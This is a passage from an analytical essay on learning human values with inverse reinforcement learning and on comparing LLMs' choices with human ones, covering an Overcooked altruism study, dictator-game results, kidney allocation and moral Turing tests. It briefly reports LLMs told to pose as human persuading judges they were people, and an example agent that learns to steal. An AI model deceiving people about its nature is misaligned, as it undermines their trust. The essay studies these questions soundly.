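5. The algorithm compares how often the policy visits each state of the game with how often people did.
6. It raises the reward for states that people visited more often than the agent, lowers it for states that the agent visited more often, and goes back to step 4.

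The correction in step 6 is a subtraction:

correction = *μ*(people) − *μ*(agent)

Here *μ* is the expected number of visits to a state. Suppose people stand at the bridge with an onion in 16 traces out of 100 and the agent does so in 5. The difference of 0.11 is positive, so the reward for standing there goes up and the agent will go there more often under the next policy. The corrections stop when the agent visits each state about as often as people do.

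The procedure is therefore designed to produce an agent that behaves like the group. If the agent shares about as often as the people in its training set, this shows that the training worked and supports the first of the five claims. It does not yet show that the reward that produces this match is the one that motivated the people.

The number of traces is hard to reconcile with the average amounts of sharing. If 476 onions went to the bridge, the other 2,482 were enough for at most 827 soups, so players shared at least 0.58 onions per soup. But the two group averages imply only about 0.18 for the whole sample. An average of individual ratios can differ from a ratio of totals, especially if some players shared a lot and delivered no soup, but this gap is large. The 0.18 figure is closer to the proportion of all traces that ended at the bridge, 16%. Readers who want to rely on the exact averages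 can check them against the researchers' public data.

The 18 numbers also limit what the reward can depend on, because they leave out the exclamation mark, the scores, the time left and whether the other chef has helped before. A participant may have shared because the other chef asked for help or was losing. The learned reward cannot represent either reason directly, although it may partly capture them through other features, such as whether the other chef has an onion.

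After training, the researchers compared the values of three features in each group's reward. Onions in the pot, which are the point of the game, had a high value in both. An onion on the bridge and the other chef having an onion each had a higher value in the reward from Latino play than in the reward from White play.

### What the Sharing Ratio measures

Oliveira and colleagues use a measure they call the Sharing Ratio to say how altruistic each agent is. They take a path that ends in sharing and a path that ends in cooking, and calculate the average reward per step along each:

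average reward = (1/*n*) Σ norm(*r*ₜ)

Sharing Ratio = average reward for sharing ÷ average reward for cooking

In this formula, *n* is the number of steps, *r*ₜ is the learned reward at step *t*, and "norm" rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaled rewards were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the sharing path and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the cooking path, the averages would be 0.4 and 0.5, and the ratio would be 0.8.

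The ratio compares two learned rewards rather than counting shared onions, so it can rise without any change in what the agent does. For example, an agent that always takes whichever of two equally long paths has the higher reward would never share at a ratio of 0.5 or 0.8. Strictly, a higher ratio means that the learned reward for sharing is higher relative to the one for cooking, although the researchers write that it means the agent behaves more altruistically.

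The ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino play than for the agent trained on White play. Both ratios fell between those of an agent trained to share every onion and an agent trained never to share. What these results mean depends on whose paths the researchers scored. In the main text, they write that the paths came from the human participants' traces, but in a figure caption they attribute them to the AI agents. In an interview for the University of Washington's *Can Machines Learn Morality* (2025), Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, says that the trained AI played the same game as the participants. This doesn't settle whose paths were scored, because an agent can play the game without its paths going into the ratio.

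For the original kitchen, the main text is more plausible. The non-altruistic agent shares no onions, so it would have no sharing path of its own to score, yet the researchers report a ratio above zero for it. They explain that sharing and cooking paths have some rewarded features in common, such as the chef having an onion. This explanation makes sense if they applied each learned reward to paths that people had taken. The ratio would then describe how the reward function scores those paths, and finding out how often the agents share would require looking at their play.

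The researchers also calculated the ratio for six new kitchen layouts, without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same number in one. The reward from Latino play gave the higher ratio in every layout. No participants played in these kitchens, so the paths must have come from somewhere other than the human traces, and the ratios can't be compared with human sharing. The test does show that a reward defined on features such as "onion on bridge" can still be applied when the layout changes, unlike a list of positions and moves copied from the old kitchen.

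### From onions to money

Oliveira and colleagues then gave the agents a harder test, a game about money. The agent starts with 5 units and its partner with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lose 1 unit with probability 0.8 or 2 units with probability 0.2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the partner receives 2. At each step, the agent either keeps its money or gives 1 unit to the partner.

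This game has no onions, so the researchers matched its features to the kitchen's by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", and "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". They kept each feature's value from the kitchen, so having money is worth 1 to every agent. The partner having money is worth 0.08 to the agent trained on games by White players and 0.27 to the agent trained on games by Latino players. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 whenever the agent's balance falls to zero. The agents learned to play by trial and error over 100,000 practice games.

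A simplified version with a single step shows what the two weights do. Suppose that the partner has no money and the agent can give it a unit. The gift earns the agent *w*, the weight it puts on the partner having money. If the gift makes the agent run out, it loses the reward of 1 for having money and also pays the penalty of 1, which costs it 2 in all. If *p* is the probability that the gift makes it run out, the agent does best to give when

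*w* > 2*p*, or *p* < *w*/2

| Agent | Weight on the partner having money | Gives if its risk of running out is below |
|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | never gives |
| Trained on White play | 0.08 | 4% |
| Trained on Latino play | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 50% |

This leaves out later steps and the partner's own expenses. Suppose the agent has 3 units and gives one away. Its next expense then has a 20% chance of taking the 2 units it has left, which is too risky for either of the agents trained on a cultural group. With 4 units, neither runs any risk in that step, so both would give. In the full game they can behave differently because they plan further ahead, and a gift now can slightly raise the chance of running out before the next salary. The researchers also tried a version in which the larger expense came up only 10% of the time. There, the single-step rule already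 separates the agents at 3 units, since a 10% risk is acceptable to the agent trained on Latino play but too high for the other.

In the full game, the agent trained on Latino play donated more often than the one trained on White play. Both agents also tended to donate more when they had plenty of money and the partner had run out. This is a kind of sensitivity to need, and it follows from how the researchers defined the features. The feature for the partner is worth *w* if the partner has any money, and nothing otherwise. A partner with 1 unit therefore counts as much as a partner with 15, so the agent is rewarded for keeping the partner from running out of money but not for reducing inequality.

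The order of the two agents was also close to guaranteed once the weights were in place. Let *A* be the total reward an agent gets from its own balance over a game, and *B* the number of steps at which its partner has money. One agent maximises *A* + 0.08*B*, and the other maximises *A* + 0.27*B*. If both play optimally, neither could do better by its own standard if it adopted the other's policy:

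*A*(Latino) + 0.27*B*(Latino) ≥ *A*(White) + 0.27*B*(White)

*A*(White) + 0.08*B*(White) ≥ *A*(Latino) + 0.08*B*(Latino)

Adding these inequalities and cancelling gives 0.19 × [*B*(Latino) − *B*(White)] ≥ 0. The agent with the larger weight therefore keeps its partner supplied with money for at least as much of the time as the other agent does. The simulation also shows how large the difference is, but that depends on the penalty the researchers chose. If the penalty were 9, the total loss from running out would be 10, and the limits in the table for the two trained agents would fall to 0.8% and 2.7%.

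The important step was translating onions into money, and the researchers could have done it differently. Among the 18 numbers, "agent has onion" seems closer to "I have the resource" than "onions in pot" does. The researchers also left "onion on bridge" out of the money game, although its value differed between the groups too. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made the connection by hand, and they propose testing whether Latino and White participants really differ in the donation game. Until someone does this, the result is an untested prediction about people's generosity with money.

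### Two rewards that fit the same sharing

Even if everyone accepted that translation, the weights it carries over might be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one player gets a reward of 0.3 whenever an onion arrives on the bridge. Perhaps she enjoys the move, or thinks she is supposed to make it. Another player gets 0.3 whenever his partner picks up an onion from the bridge, because he wants the partner to have it. If the partner always collects the onion, each player earns 0.3 for sharing. They will therefore share in the same circumstances, and more data from that kitchen will not show which reward a player has.

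The money game has no bridge, so the first player's reward has nothing to apply to. Her weight on the partner having money is therefore 0, and she never donates. The second player's weight is 0.3, so under the single-step rule he donates to a partner who has no money whenever his own risk is below 15%.

Oliveira and colleagues found higher values for both features in Latino play, so their reward combines the two. Other combinations might fit the traces about as well. "Other agent has onion" is especially hard to interpret because each trace ends when the player lets go of the onion, before the partner can pick it up. If the partner has an onion during a trace, it may be an earlier gift or one the partner fetched from its own store, and the feature takes the same value either way.

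Researchers call a reward identifiable if the data single it out from the alternatives. Identifying rewards has been a problem since inverse reinforcement learning began. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, and called the size of that set a key issue. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every behaviour is optimal under it. They used rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. One of these, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, is a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. The penalty leads to a simpler reward, but people's real motives may be more complicated.

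Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data. They point out that several rewards often fit equally well even with infinite data. One source of this ambiguity is a transformation called potential shaping. Give every state *s* of the game an arbitrary number φ(*s*), and change the reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s*′ like this:

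new reward = old reward + γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. In the sum of rewards along a path, each φ that enters at one step cancels out at the next, leaving only a term for the starting point. That term is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy is the same under the old and new rewards.

The two invented players differ in exactly this way. Suppose γ is 1, and φ is −0.3 while an onion is on the bridge and 0 otherwise. The first player's reward then becomes 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 when the onion arrives and 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 when the partner takes it, the same as the second player's rewards. This change doesn't affect behaviour in the kitchen, but it determines whether anyone donates in the money game.

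### Preferences and mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that the players know how to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Because people make mistakes, an observer has to infer both from the same behaviour, and many pairs of reward and planner fit that behaviour perfectly.

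A player who leaves an onion on the bridge may want to help her partner and know how to do it. She may instead want to win and misjudge how much time sharing takes. She may even want to hinder her partner and be very bad at it. The third explanation is absurd, but the data do not rule it out, because it pairs the opposite reward with a planner that always picks the worst action, and these two reversals cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some of the absurd pairs of reward and planner are about as simple as the sensible one. To choose between them, an observer has to assume something about what people want or how they go wrong, and cannot get that assumption from the behaviour itself.

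Confusion causes the same difficulty in public goods games, where people contribute almost as much to computers as to other people. An algorithm that assumes these players understand the game will wrongly infer that they care strongly about the computers' welfare.

Maximum-entropy IRL, the method Oliveira and colleagues used, assumes that people take a path more often the more total reward it brings, but do not always take the best one. This allows for random slips, but not for a systematic mistake that most players share, such as thinking that helping the other chef will raise their own score. The algorithm would treat such a mistake as a preference.

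### Norms that depend on the past

Some moral behaviour may not fit a reward of this kind. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that people judge an act by what the agent intended, what reasons it had, which norms applied and what it would have done otherwise, as well as by what happened. An agent that has only a reward inferred from behaviour might know what to do without knowing why. For example, one person might call a nurse for a patient in pain, while another holds the patient's hand. Someone who looks only at their actions could miss that both are following the same norm.

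They illustrate one danger with a shop. An agent has $50, and a trinket that costs $30 is worth $60 to it. If it is caught stealing, it loses 100. Buying the trinket leaves it 30 better off, while stealing brings, on average, 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught. Ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing is better for the agent than buying whenever that chance is below 30%. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning will then steal, and a system that learns its reward by watching that agent will learn to steal too.

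Better examples could avoid this, but Arnold and colleagues' other argument applies even when the examples are perfect. For example, two chefs might take turns, so that a chef may keep an onion if she shared the last one but should share it if she kept the last one. The kitchen looks the same each time she stands at the onion store, but the right action depends on what she did last time. Arnold and colleagues construct a similar case with three states and two norms. In the middle state, the agent has to go one way if it came from the left and the other way if it came from the right.

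No reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state requires the agent to follow the norms. A standard theorem guarantees that, for any such reward, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state earns as much as any other. In the middle state, such a policy breaks the norms half the time. If the reward makes both actions equally good, alternating between them correctly is also optimal, but so is every incorrect pattern.

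In the Overcooked study, participants whom the bot had helped in Round 2 shared more in Round 3, perhaps because they felt they should pass the kindness on. The learned rewards cannot reproduce this because they come only from Round 1, and none of the 18 numbers records whether anyone has helped the player before. An agent with such a reward treats a generous partner and a selfish one alike if the kitchen looks the same.

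A straightforward technical remedy is to add the relevant history to the description of the state, for example with a nineteenth number that records whether the partner had helped. Arnold and colleagues accept this but point out that the inference algorithm cannot determine what to add. Recording the whole history would not work, because the agent would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalise. Somebody has to decide which past events matter morally, and that is a large part of what the system was supposed to learn.

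They propose storing norms explicitly as logical statements and letting the agent pursue rewards only within those limits. In one of their examples, an agent on a three-by-three grid can reach either of two goals. The easier goal offers more reward, but a norm forbids it, so the agent learns to go to the other one. They object to systems that learn only rewards, but they do not think people have to write all the norms by hand. A system could learn some of them from instructions in ordinary language, or from behaviour by inferring a rule with memory instead of a reward.

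### What different kitchens and partners can reveal

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application, in which case the problem of identifiability does not matter. If someone only wants a partner for the original kitchen, it makes no difference whether the reward attaches to the bridge or to the other chef. It can matter if they want to use the reward elsewhere, and claiming that an agent has learned a value usually means that it will act on that value elsewhere. Oliveira and colleagues therefore still face the problem with the money game.

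A more useful answer is to watch the same people in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch agree in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. But if people choose somewhat randomly, and the observer knows in what way, then watching them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can identify it up to a constant. The unknown constant matters little, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change what the agent prefers.

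Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this idea directly to altruism, by changing the partner. For two players, they write the first player's total reward as

*R*₁ = *r*₁ + λ₁*r*₂

where *r*₁ is what the first player wants for herself, *r*₂ is what her partner wants, and λ₁ is her altruism. If λ₁ is 1, she cares about the partner as much as about herself. If it is 0, she is selfish, and if it is negative, she is willing to lose something to make the partner worse off.

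Suppose that Ana keeps passing onions to Ben, who loves to cook. She may care about Ben, or she may like passing onions. Suppose she then plays with Carla, who cares only about delivering soup. If Ana cares about her partners, she will stop passing onions and start clearing Carla's path to the counter. If she likes passing onions, she will keep passing them. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, observing each player in two groups is enough to determine every λ exactly and each player's own reward up to a constant, provided that the two groups change the consequences of the player's actions in sufficiently different ways. With only one group, the rewards remain ambiguous even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is.

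The researchers tested the method in a simulated kitchen based on Overcooked, with three chefs who worked in pairs. One chef wanted to cook, one wanted to deliver soup and one wanted to do both. All of them were selfish or slightly hostile to their partners. The algorithm received 1,000 recorded games, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its error in estimating the chefs' own rewards was 0.225 with one pair and 0.016 with three. Its error in estimating their altruism fell from 0.076 to 0.008.

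Oliveira and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to build new partners with any chosen level of altruism. This is relevant to their main argument for the method, which is that it goes beyond mimicry. They acknowledge that an agent trained only to copy each group's actions would also reproduce the group's average behaviour. But they say a reward has the advantage that an agent can apply it wherever the same features reappear.

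In the simulated kitchen, that advantage depended on getting the reward right. With data from three pairs, the method imitated the ideal partner far more accurately than plain copying did, and the other chef did far better. With data from one pair, the other chef still did better than with copying, but the method imitated the ideal partner less accurately (an error of 0.340, against 0.188 for copying). Villin and Dimitrakakis warn that an agent built to be altruistic can turn out to be adversarial if the algorithm has not separated altruism from a player's own wants.

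These results come from simulated chefs who fit the model. The proof assumes that players know what their partners want and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The second assumption was probably not true of the Maasai men who played the trust game differently when it had an osotua label. The simulated chefs also chose their actions according to the formula for imperfect rationality that the researchers used in their analysis. In a separate test on random three-player games, a method that assumed exactly this formula did almost as well with one group as with several, so strong assumptions can make up for limited data if they are true. Villin and Dimitrakakis's preferred method makes weaker assumptions about how players choose, but they say it is unclear whether its measure of departures from optimal play captures human irrationality.

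In the Overcooked study, every Round 1 participant faced the same kind of partner in the same kitchen, so the training data did not allow such comparisons. The researchers could make a small change to help with this, programming the bot to ignore onions on the bridge in some rounds. A participant who wants the other chef to have onions should soon stop leaving them there, while one who enjoys leaving them, or thinks the game requires it, may carry on. The researchers could also give the right-hand chef a full store of onions beside the stove and see who still shares.

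## Comparing an AI system's choices and judgements with human ones

The Overcooked agents matched people's play because the researchers trained them until they did. Developers do not usually train LLMs to copy people's gifts in a dictator game, so it is an open question whether an LLM divides money or judges a dilemma as people do. Researchers often answer it by comparing the LLM's average response with people's. Such a comparison can support only the weakest of the five claims, and only if it is done well.

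### Setting up the comparison

An AI system and the humans it is compared with need to do the same task. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, found that GPT-3.5's suggestions in the dictator game were more altruistic than human play. But the model was advising someone else, while human dictators decide about money they could keep. People may well recommend more generosity than they practise, so comparing the model's advice with human advice would be fairer.

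Incentives are harder to equalise. An LLM has no use for £10, so it loses nothing by being generous when a researcher asks it to divide the money. Some researchers have let models earn tokens, the units in which companies charge for LLM use, but it is unclear what use a model would have for those either. The closest human comparison is with people making hypothetical choices, such as the students in 1986 who mostly said they would split $20 equally.

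The choice of human experiment can greatly change the result. Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026), in *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"), had five models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, divide $10 while answering as men or women with various profiles. The "men" gave $3.57 on average and the "women" $4.18. The human figures, $0.82 for men and $1.60 for women, came from a 1998 experiment by Eckel and Grossman in which not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. The models gave more than four times as much as the human men when answering as men, and more than two and a half times as much as the human women when answering as women. Compared with the $2.80 that Engel's meta-analysis would predict, the "men" gave only about a quarter more and the "women" about half more.

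The models came closer to the human difference between men and women ($0.61, against $0.78) than to the amounts that men and women gave. A researcher could therefore call the models fairly human or not, depending on whether they reported only the difference or only the amounts.

Comparisons also depend on what counts as a participant. Parshakov and colleagues collected 1,000 decisions, but from five models and twenty profiles, which allow at most 100 combinations. Asking one LLM the same question a hundred times mostly shows how much its answers vary by chance, whereas asking a hundred people shows how much people differ.

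### Two groups that give 28%

Suppose everyone in one group gives away £2.80 of £10. In another group, 44 people out of 100 give nothing and 56 give £5. The average gift in both groups is 28% of the £10.

| | Everyone gives £2.80 | Some give nothing, some give £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | £2.80 | £2.80 |
| Most common gift | £2.80 | £5 |
| Share who give nothing | 0% | 44% |
| Standard deviation | £0 | £2.48 |

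The two groups have no gift amounts in common. To make the uniform group look like the divided one, 44 people would have to give £2.80 less and 56 would have to give £2.20 more, an average change of £2.46 per person. Statisticians call this average change the earth mover's distance. It is useful to report alongside the average gifts because it is zero only when the two distributions match.

The groups also seem to value different things. Under the logarithmic reward from the £3 example, someone who gives £2.80 puts a weight of 0.39 on the stranger's money. In the divided group, 56 people put a weight of 1 on it and 44 put no weight on it, so nobody has the weight of 0.39 that the average gift implies. Engel's figures show that real dictators look more like the divided group, so an LLM that gave £2.80 every time would match the human average while behaving like very few humans.

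Even when two groups' choices have the same distribution, the individuals in them may behave differently. Suppose the divided group plays twice. If generosity is a stable trait, 56% will give £5 both times and 44% will never give. If each player instead decides at random each time, with a 56% chance of giving, about 31% will give twice, 49% once and 19% never. In both cases about 56% give in each round, so distinguishing them requires a record of each player's choices across both rounds. For the same reason, an LLM that gives £5 in 56% of its answers has not reproduced a population of generous and selfish people.

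### How LLMs have played

An influential early comparison shows why the distribution of choices matters. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, compared ChatGPT's choices in several games with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. They drew one choice by the chatbot and one by a random person, and checked which was more common among people. GPT-4 did well on this test, and where it differed from people it tended to be more altruistic and cooperative. But a program that always made the most common human choice could never lose this test, even though people in any population make different choices.

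Repeated games can reveal differences that a single choice cannot. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play the prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. If its partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Playing with a partner who always cooperated would not have revealed this unforgiving behaviour.

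In 2026, researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Perm reported on ten models from the United States, China and Russia in the *Journal of the New Economic Association*. According to the news site Rambler, the models gave 41% to 68% more than people in the dictator game. If people give 28% of the pot, the models gave between 39% and 47%, close to an equal split. When the rules also allowed dictators to take money, the models took it 29% less often than people, and took less when they did. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and LLaMA were closest to people, while GPT-4-mini and Qwen were the most generous. Petr Parshakov, who led the project, told Rambler that it is more accurate to speak of behaviour that looks altruistic than of inner altruism.

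Not all models are more generous than people. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) also tested ten models and found four that were consistently more generous than people, two that were consistently less generous, and four whose generosity changed with the size of the stakes. An average over all ten would hide these differences. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, likewise found that how well LLMs matched people in dictator games varied with the model and the prompt.

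Polachek and colleagues also compared each model's offers in the ultimatum game and the dictator game. A proposer who worries about rejection should offer more in the ultimatum game, but only five of the ten models did. The other five showed no sign that the threat of rejection raised their offers.

Avoiding rejection can also look like kindness. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that LLMs in the ultimatum game sometimes maximised their own payoff, sometimes played like people and sometimes gave away a very large share. A brief on the paper from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, calls this last pattern "altruistic mode" and describes it as giving away considerably more than half. But Araujo and Uhlig conclude that these offers reflect the risk of rejection rather than benevolence.

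That explanation implies a strange view of other players. A proposer who offers £6 out of £10 keeps at most £4, while one who offers £5 keeps £5 if the responder accepts. For a player who cares only about money, offering £6 is therefore better only if responders would reject an equal split more than one time in five. A model that offers £6 for this reason is not especially kind, and it predicts people's responses poorly.

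Newer models do not always contribute more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied public goods games in which players could punish one another. Reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering, often left others to contribute. OpenAI's o1 models struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary LLMs cooperated at high levels.

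Confusion about the payoffs may explain much of what people contribute. A model that contributes less than people may be more selfish, or it may only have understood the rules better. Lower contributions therefore don't establish that reasoning makes a model less moral. Running the same game with computers as partners would help distinguish these explanations. A model that cared about people and understood the rules should contribute only when people benefit.

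### Choosing who gets a kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, told nine LLMs that two patients needed the only available kidney and that whoever went without it would probably die within a year. They then compared the models' choices with those people had made in earlier experiments. They presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, but the models, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and 2025, so later models may behave differently.

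In one experiment, each model chose between the patients in 14 pairs, 60 times per pair. The patients differed in age, in how much they drank before their diagnosis and in how many dependents they had. When only age or only drinking differed, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, which preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. They disagreed about dependents; Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, tended to prefer the patient with fewer.

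A second experiment showed more clearly how the models combined these attributes. It used eight kinds of patient, each either 30 or 70 years old, a light or heavy drinker, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants generally put age first, but they might still choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and was in remission. Both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or cancer history. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 did the same for light drinkers.

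Philosophers and economists call this a lexicographic rule, because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose someone instead weighs the considerations, giving 3 points for being young, 2 for drinking little and 1.5 for being healthy. A young heavy drinker with a history of cancer scores 3 and an old, healthy light drinker scores 3.5, so the older patient gets the kidney. A rule that always puts age first picks the younger one. If two patients differ in only one respect, both rules pick the same patient. A test made up of such pairs would find perfect agreement between a system that weighs considerations and one that decides each case on a single fact.

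The researchers also used cases that earlier participants had found hard. When one patient was better on every count, more than 90% of people typically agreed on whom to choose, and the models agreed with them. When the considerations conflicted, most of the models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. They often did not let child dependents outweigh a record of serious crimes. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to time on the waiting list. On a benchmark of 90 easy cases and 10 contested ones, a model would score 90% if it agreed with the majority on every easy case but on none of the contested ones.

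### What the majority verdict hides

When Dickerson and colleagues added "Flip a coin" as a third option in the 14 pairs, people chose it in many kinds of cases. The models almost never did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most, did so much less than people. The researchers also tried replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". This affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

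Comparing majority verdicts cannot show whether a model's answers are distributed as people's are. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people choose patient A, 30 choose patient B and 10 flip a coin. A model that always chooses A has the same majority verdict as these people, and so does a model that chooses A 60% of the time, B 30% of the time and the coin flip 10% of the time. Only the second model matches the human distribution. The first would have to change 40% of its answers to do so.

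Scoring a model against individual people makes things worse. The model that always chooses A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. The model with the human distribution agrees only 46% of the time:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

Rewarding a model for agreeing with individual human answers will therefore push it towards always giving the most popular one. Comparing how often humans and the model give each answer avoids this. Across the original 14 pairs, without the coin, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. None of the eight models for which Dickerson and colleagues report a comparable figure exceeded 6.2%.

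One could object that comparing a single model with a whole population is unfair, since one person asked the same question repeatedly might also give the same answer each time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that in practice many users would ask the same model, so the spread of its answers matters. This is a good reason to worry about a hospital that relies on one LLM, but it does not show that the model is less hesitant than an individual. The coin flips are better evidence of that, because each person who chose the coin declined to decide.

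The researchers also tested whether LLMs could learn one person's values. For each of 132 people who had judged 40 pairs, they showed a model 20 of the person's decisions and asked it to predict the other 20. The models were right 51% to 64% of the time, where random guessing would average 50%, and the examples barely helped. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, so the examples did contain the information needed to make better predictions.

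Further training on people's answers helped more. Qwen-3-14B, for example, went from predicting 58% of choices correctly to predicting 77%. After training on data that included coin flips, the models began to flip coins too, but mostly not in the cases where people had hesitated. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a decision, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

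### Moral Turing tests

Another approach is to let people judge how human a system seems. Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000), in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*, considered a version in which the conversation is about morality. A judge might recognise the machine because it was better than the person, so they also described a comparative version in which the judge says which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if judges do not pick it more often than the person.

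In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison with GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and rated GPT-4's above people's on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. This is consistent with passing the comparative version of the test. When the researchers then asked which evaluations came from a computer, participants did better than chance. According to The Psychologist, about 80% of them identified the AI's text more than half the time. Someone guessing on ten pairs would have about a 38% chance of getting more than half right.

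GPT-4 thus failed to pass as human, perhaps because its answers seemed too good. The high ratings show that readers thought well of its short written evaluations, but not that GPT-4 would act on them or that it reached its verdicts by weighing the considerations it mentioned.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), one of whom works at Google DeepMind, showed participants justifications for moral and non-moral choices and asked whether a person or an LLM had written each one. Participants consistently beat chance, but their accuracy stayed below 75%, the score they would get by recognising half the texts and guessing the rest. Text length, typing errors, first-person pronouns and words such as "lives" and "save" all influenced their guesses.

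Most of those cues have little to do with morality. A developer could make an LLM harder to detect by having it write shorter answers with a few typing errors, without changing any of its moral judgements. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports an ordinary Turing test in which models instructed to adopt a human personality convinced judges that they were human more than half the time. This is useful evidence of how well models can impersonate people. It shows that these judges could not find a reliable difference in the texts they saw, but better judges or longer conversations might reveal one.

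If readers can tell which answers came from an AI system, that does not prove its moral judgement is bad either. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier version of the Google DeepMind work, compared the verdicts themselves. Both people and LLMs tended to reject utilitarian solutions to difficult dilemmas, but whether the dilemma was personal affected the LLMs' verdicts more. This difference is better evidence about moral judgement than a typing error is, and a reader trying to guess who wrote a single justification could easily miss it.

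Raters' beliefs about who wrote a judgement also distort their ratings. In the 2026 experiments, participants agreed less with a judgement when they thought an AI had written it, whether or not it had. They also tended to disagree with judgements that weighed good consequences against bad ones, possibly because they expected an AI to favour such reasoning. Hiding the author's identity is not enough to remove the bias, because participants will guess. Researchers should record the guesses and check whether the ratings depend on them.

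*Against the moral Turing test* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) argues against testing moral reasoning by imitation, because such a test rewards deception, lets poor reasoning through and may hold a system to a lower moral standard than it could reach. It recommends that designers instead build systems whose reasoning others can inspect and verify. The experiments with LLMs support the point about deception, since many of the cues that reveal an answer came from a model are easy to fake. But a blind comparison can still help researchers find out what readers will trust, which matters if people are going to take an LLM's advice.

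### Whether people are the right standard

If a researcher wants to use LLMs in place of human participants, any difference from people is an error. Parshakov says that LLMs are suitable only for preliminary modelling of human behaviour and cannot fully replace people in experiments. But someone who wants an LLM to divide money on their behalf may not want it to copy what people do.

Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States what they considered appropriate. In the British experiment, participants rated 11 ways of dividing £10, from giving nothing to giving everything. Some read that a person was deciding, and others that a person had delegated the decision to an LLM. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings show what they believed the shared norm was, which may differ from their private views.

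In both cases, people judged the equal split most appropriate, so they think a dictator should give 50%, although in experiments they give about 28%. If the models in the Perm study gave 39% to 47%, they gave more than people do and came closer to what people approve of. Calling them "misaligned with humans" for being too generous assumes that people's behaviour is the right standard.

However, people rated eight of the 11 divisions as less appropriate when an LLM made them than when a person did. The largest drop was about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly a third of a step between neighbouring answers. Even the equal split was rated lower, so some participants may have disliked delegating the decision at all. Nearly twice as many people gave the top rating to handing over the entire £10 when an LLM was the dictator, so a minority seem to expect a machine to be more selfless than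 a person.

The American experiment used the ultimatum game. Participants thought it about as appropriate for an LLM to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. But they thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from an LLM than the same offer from a person, and the difference was clearest for offers of £6 or more out of £10. An LLM in "altruistic mode" might therefore offer more than people do and still not get more credit for it.

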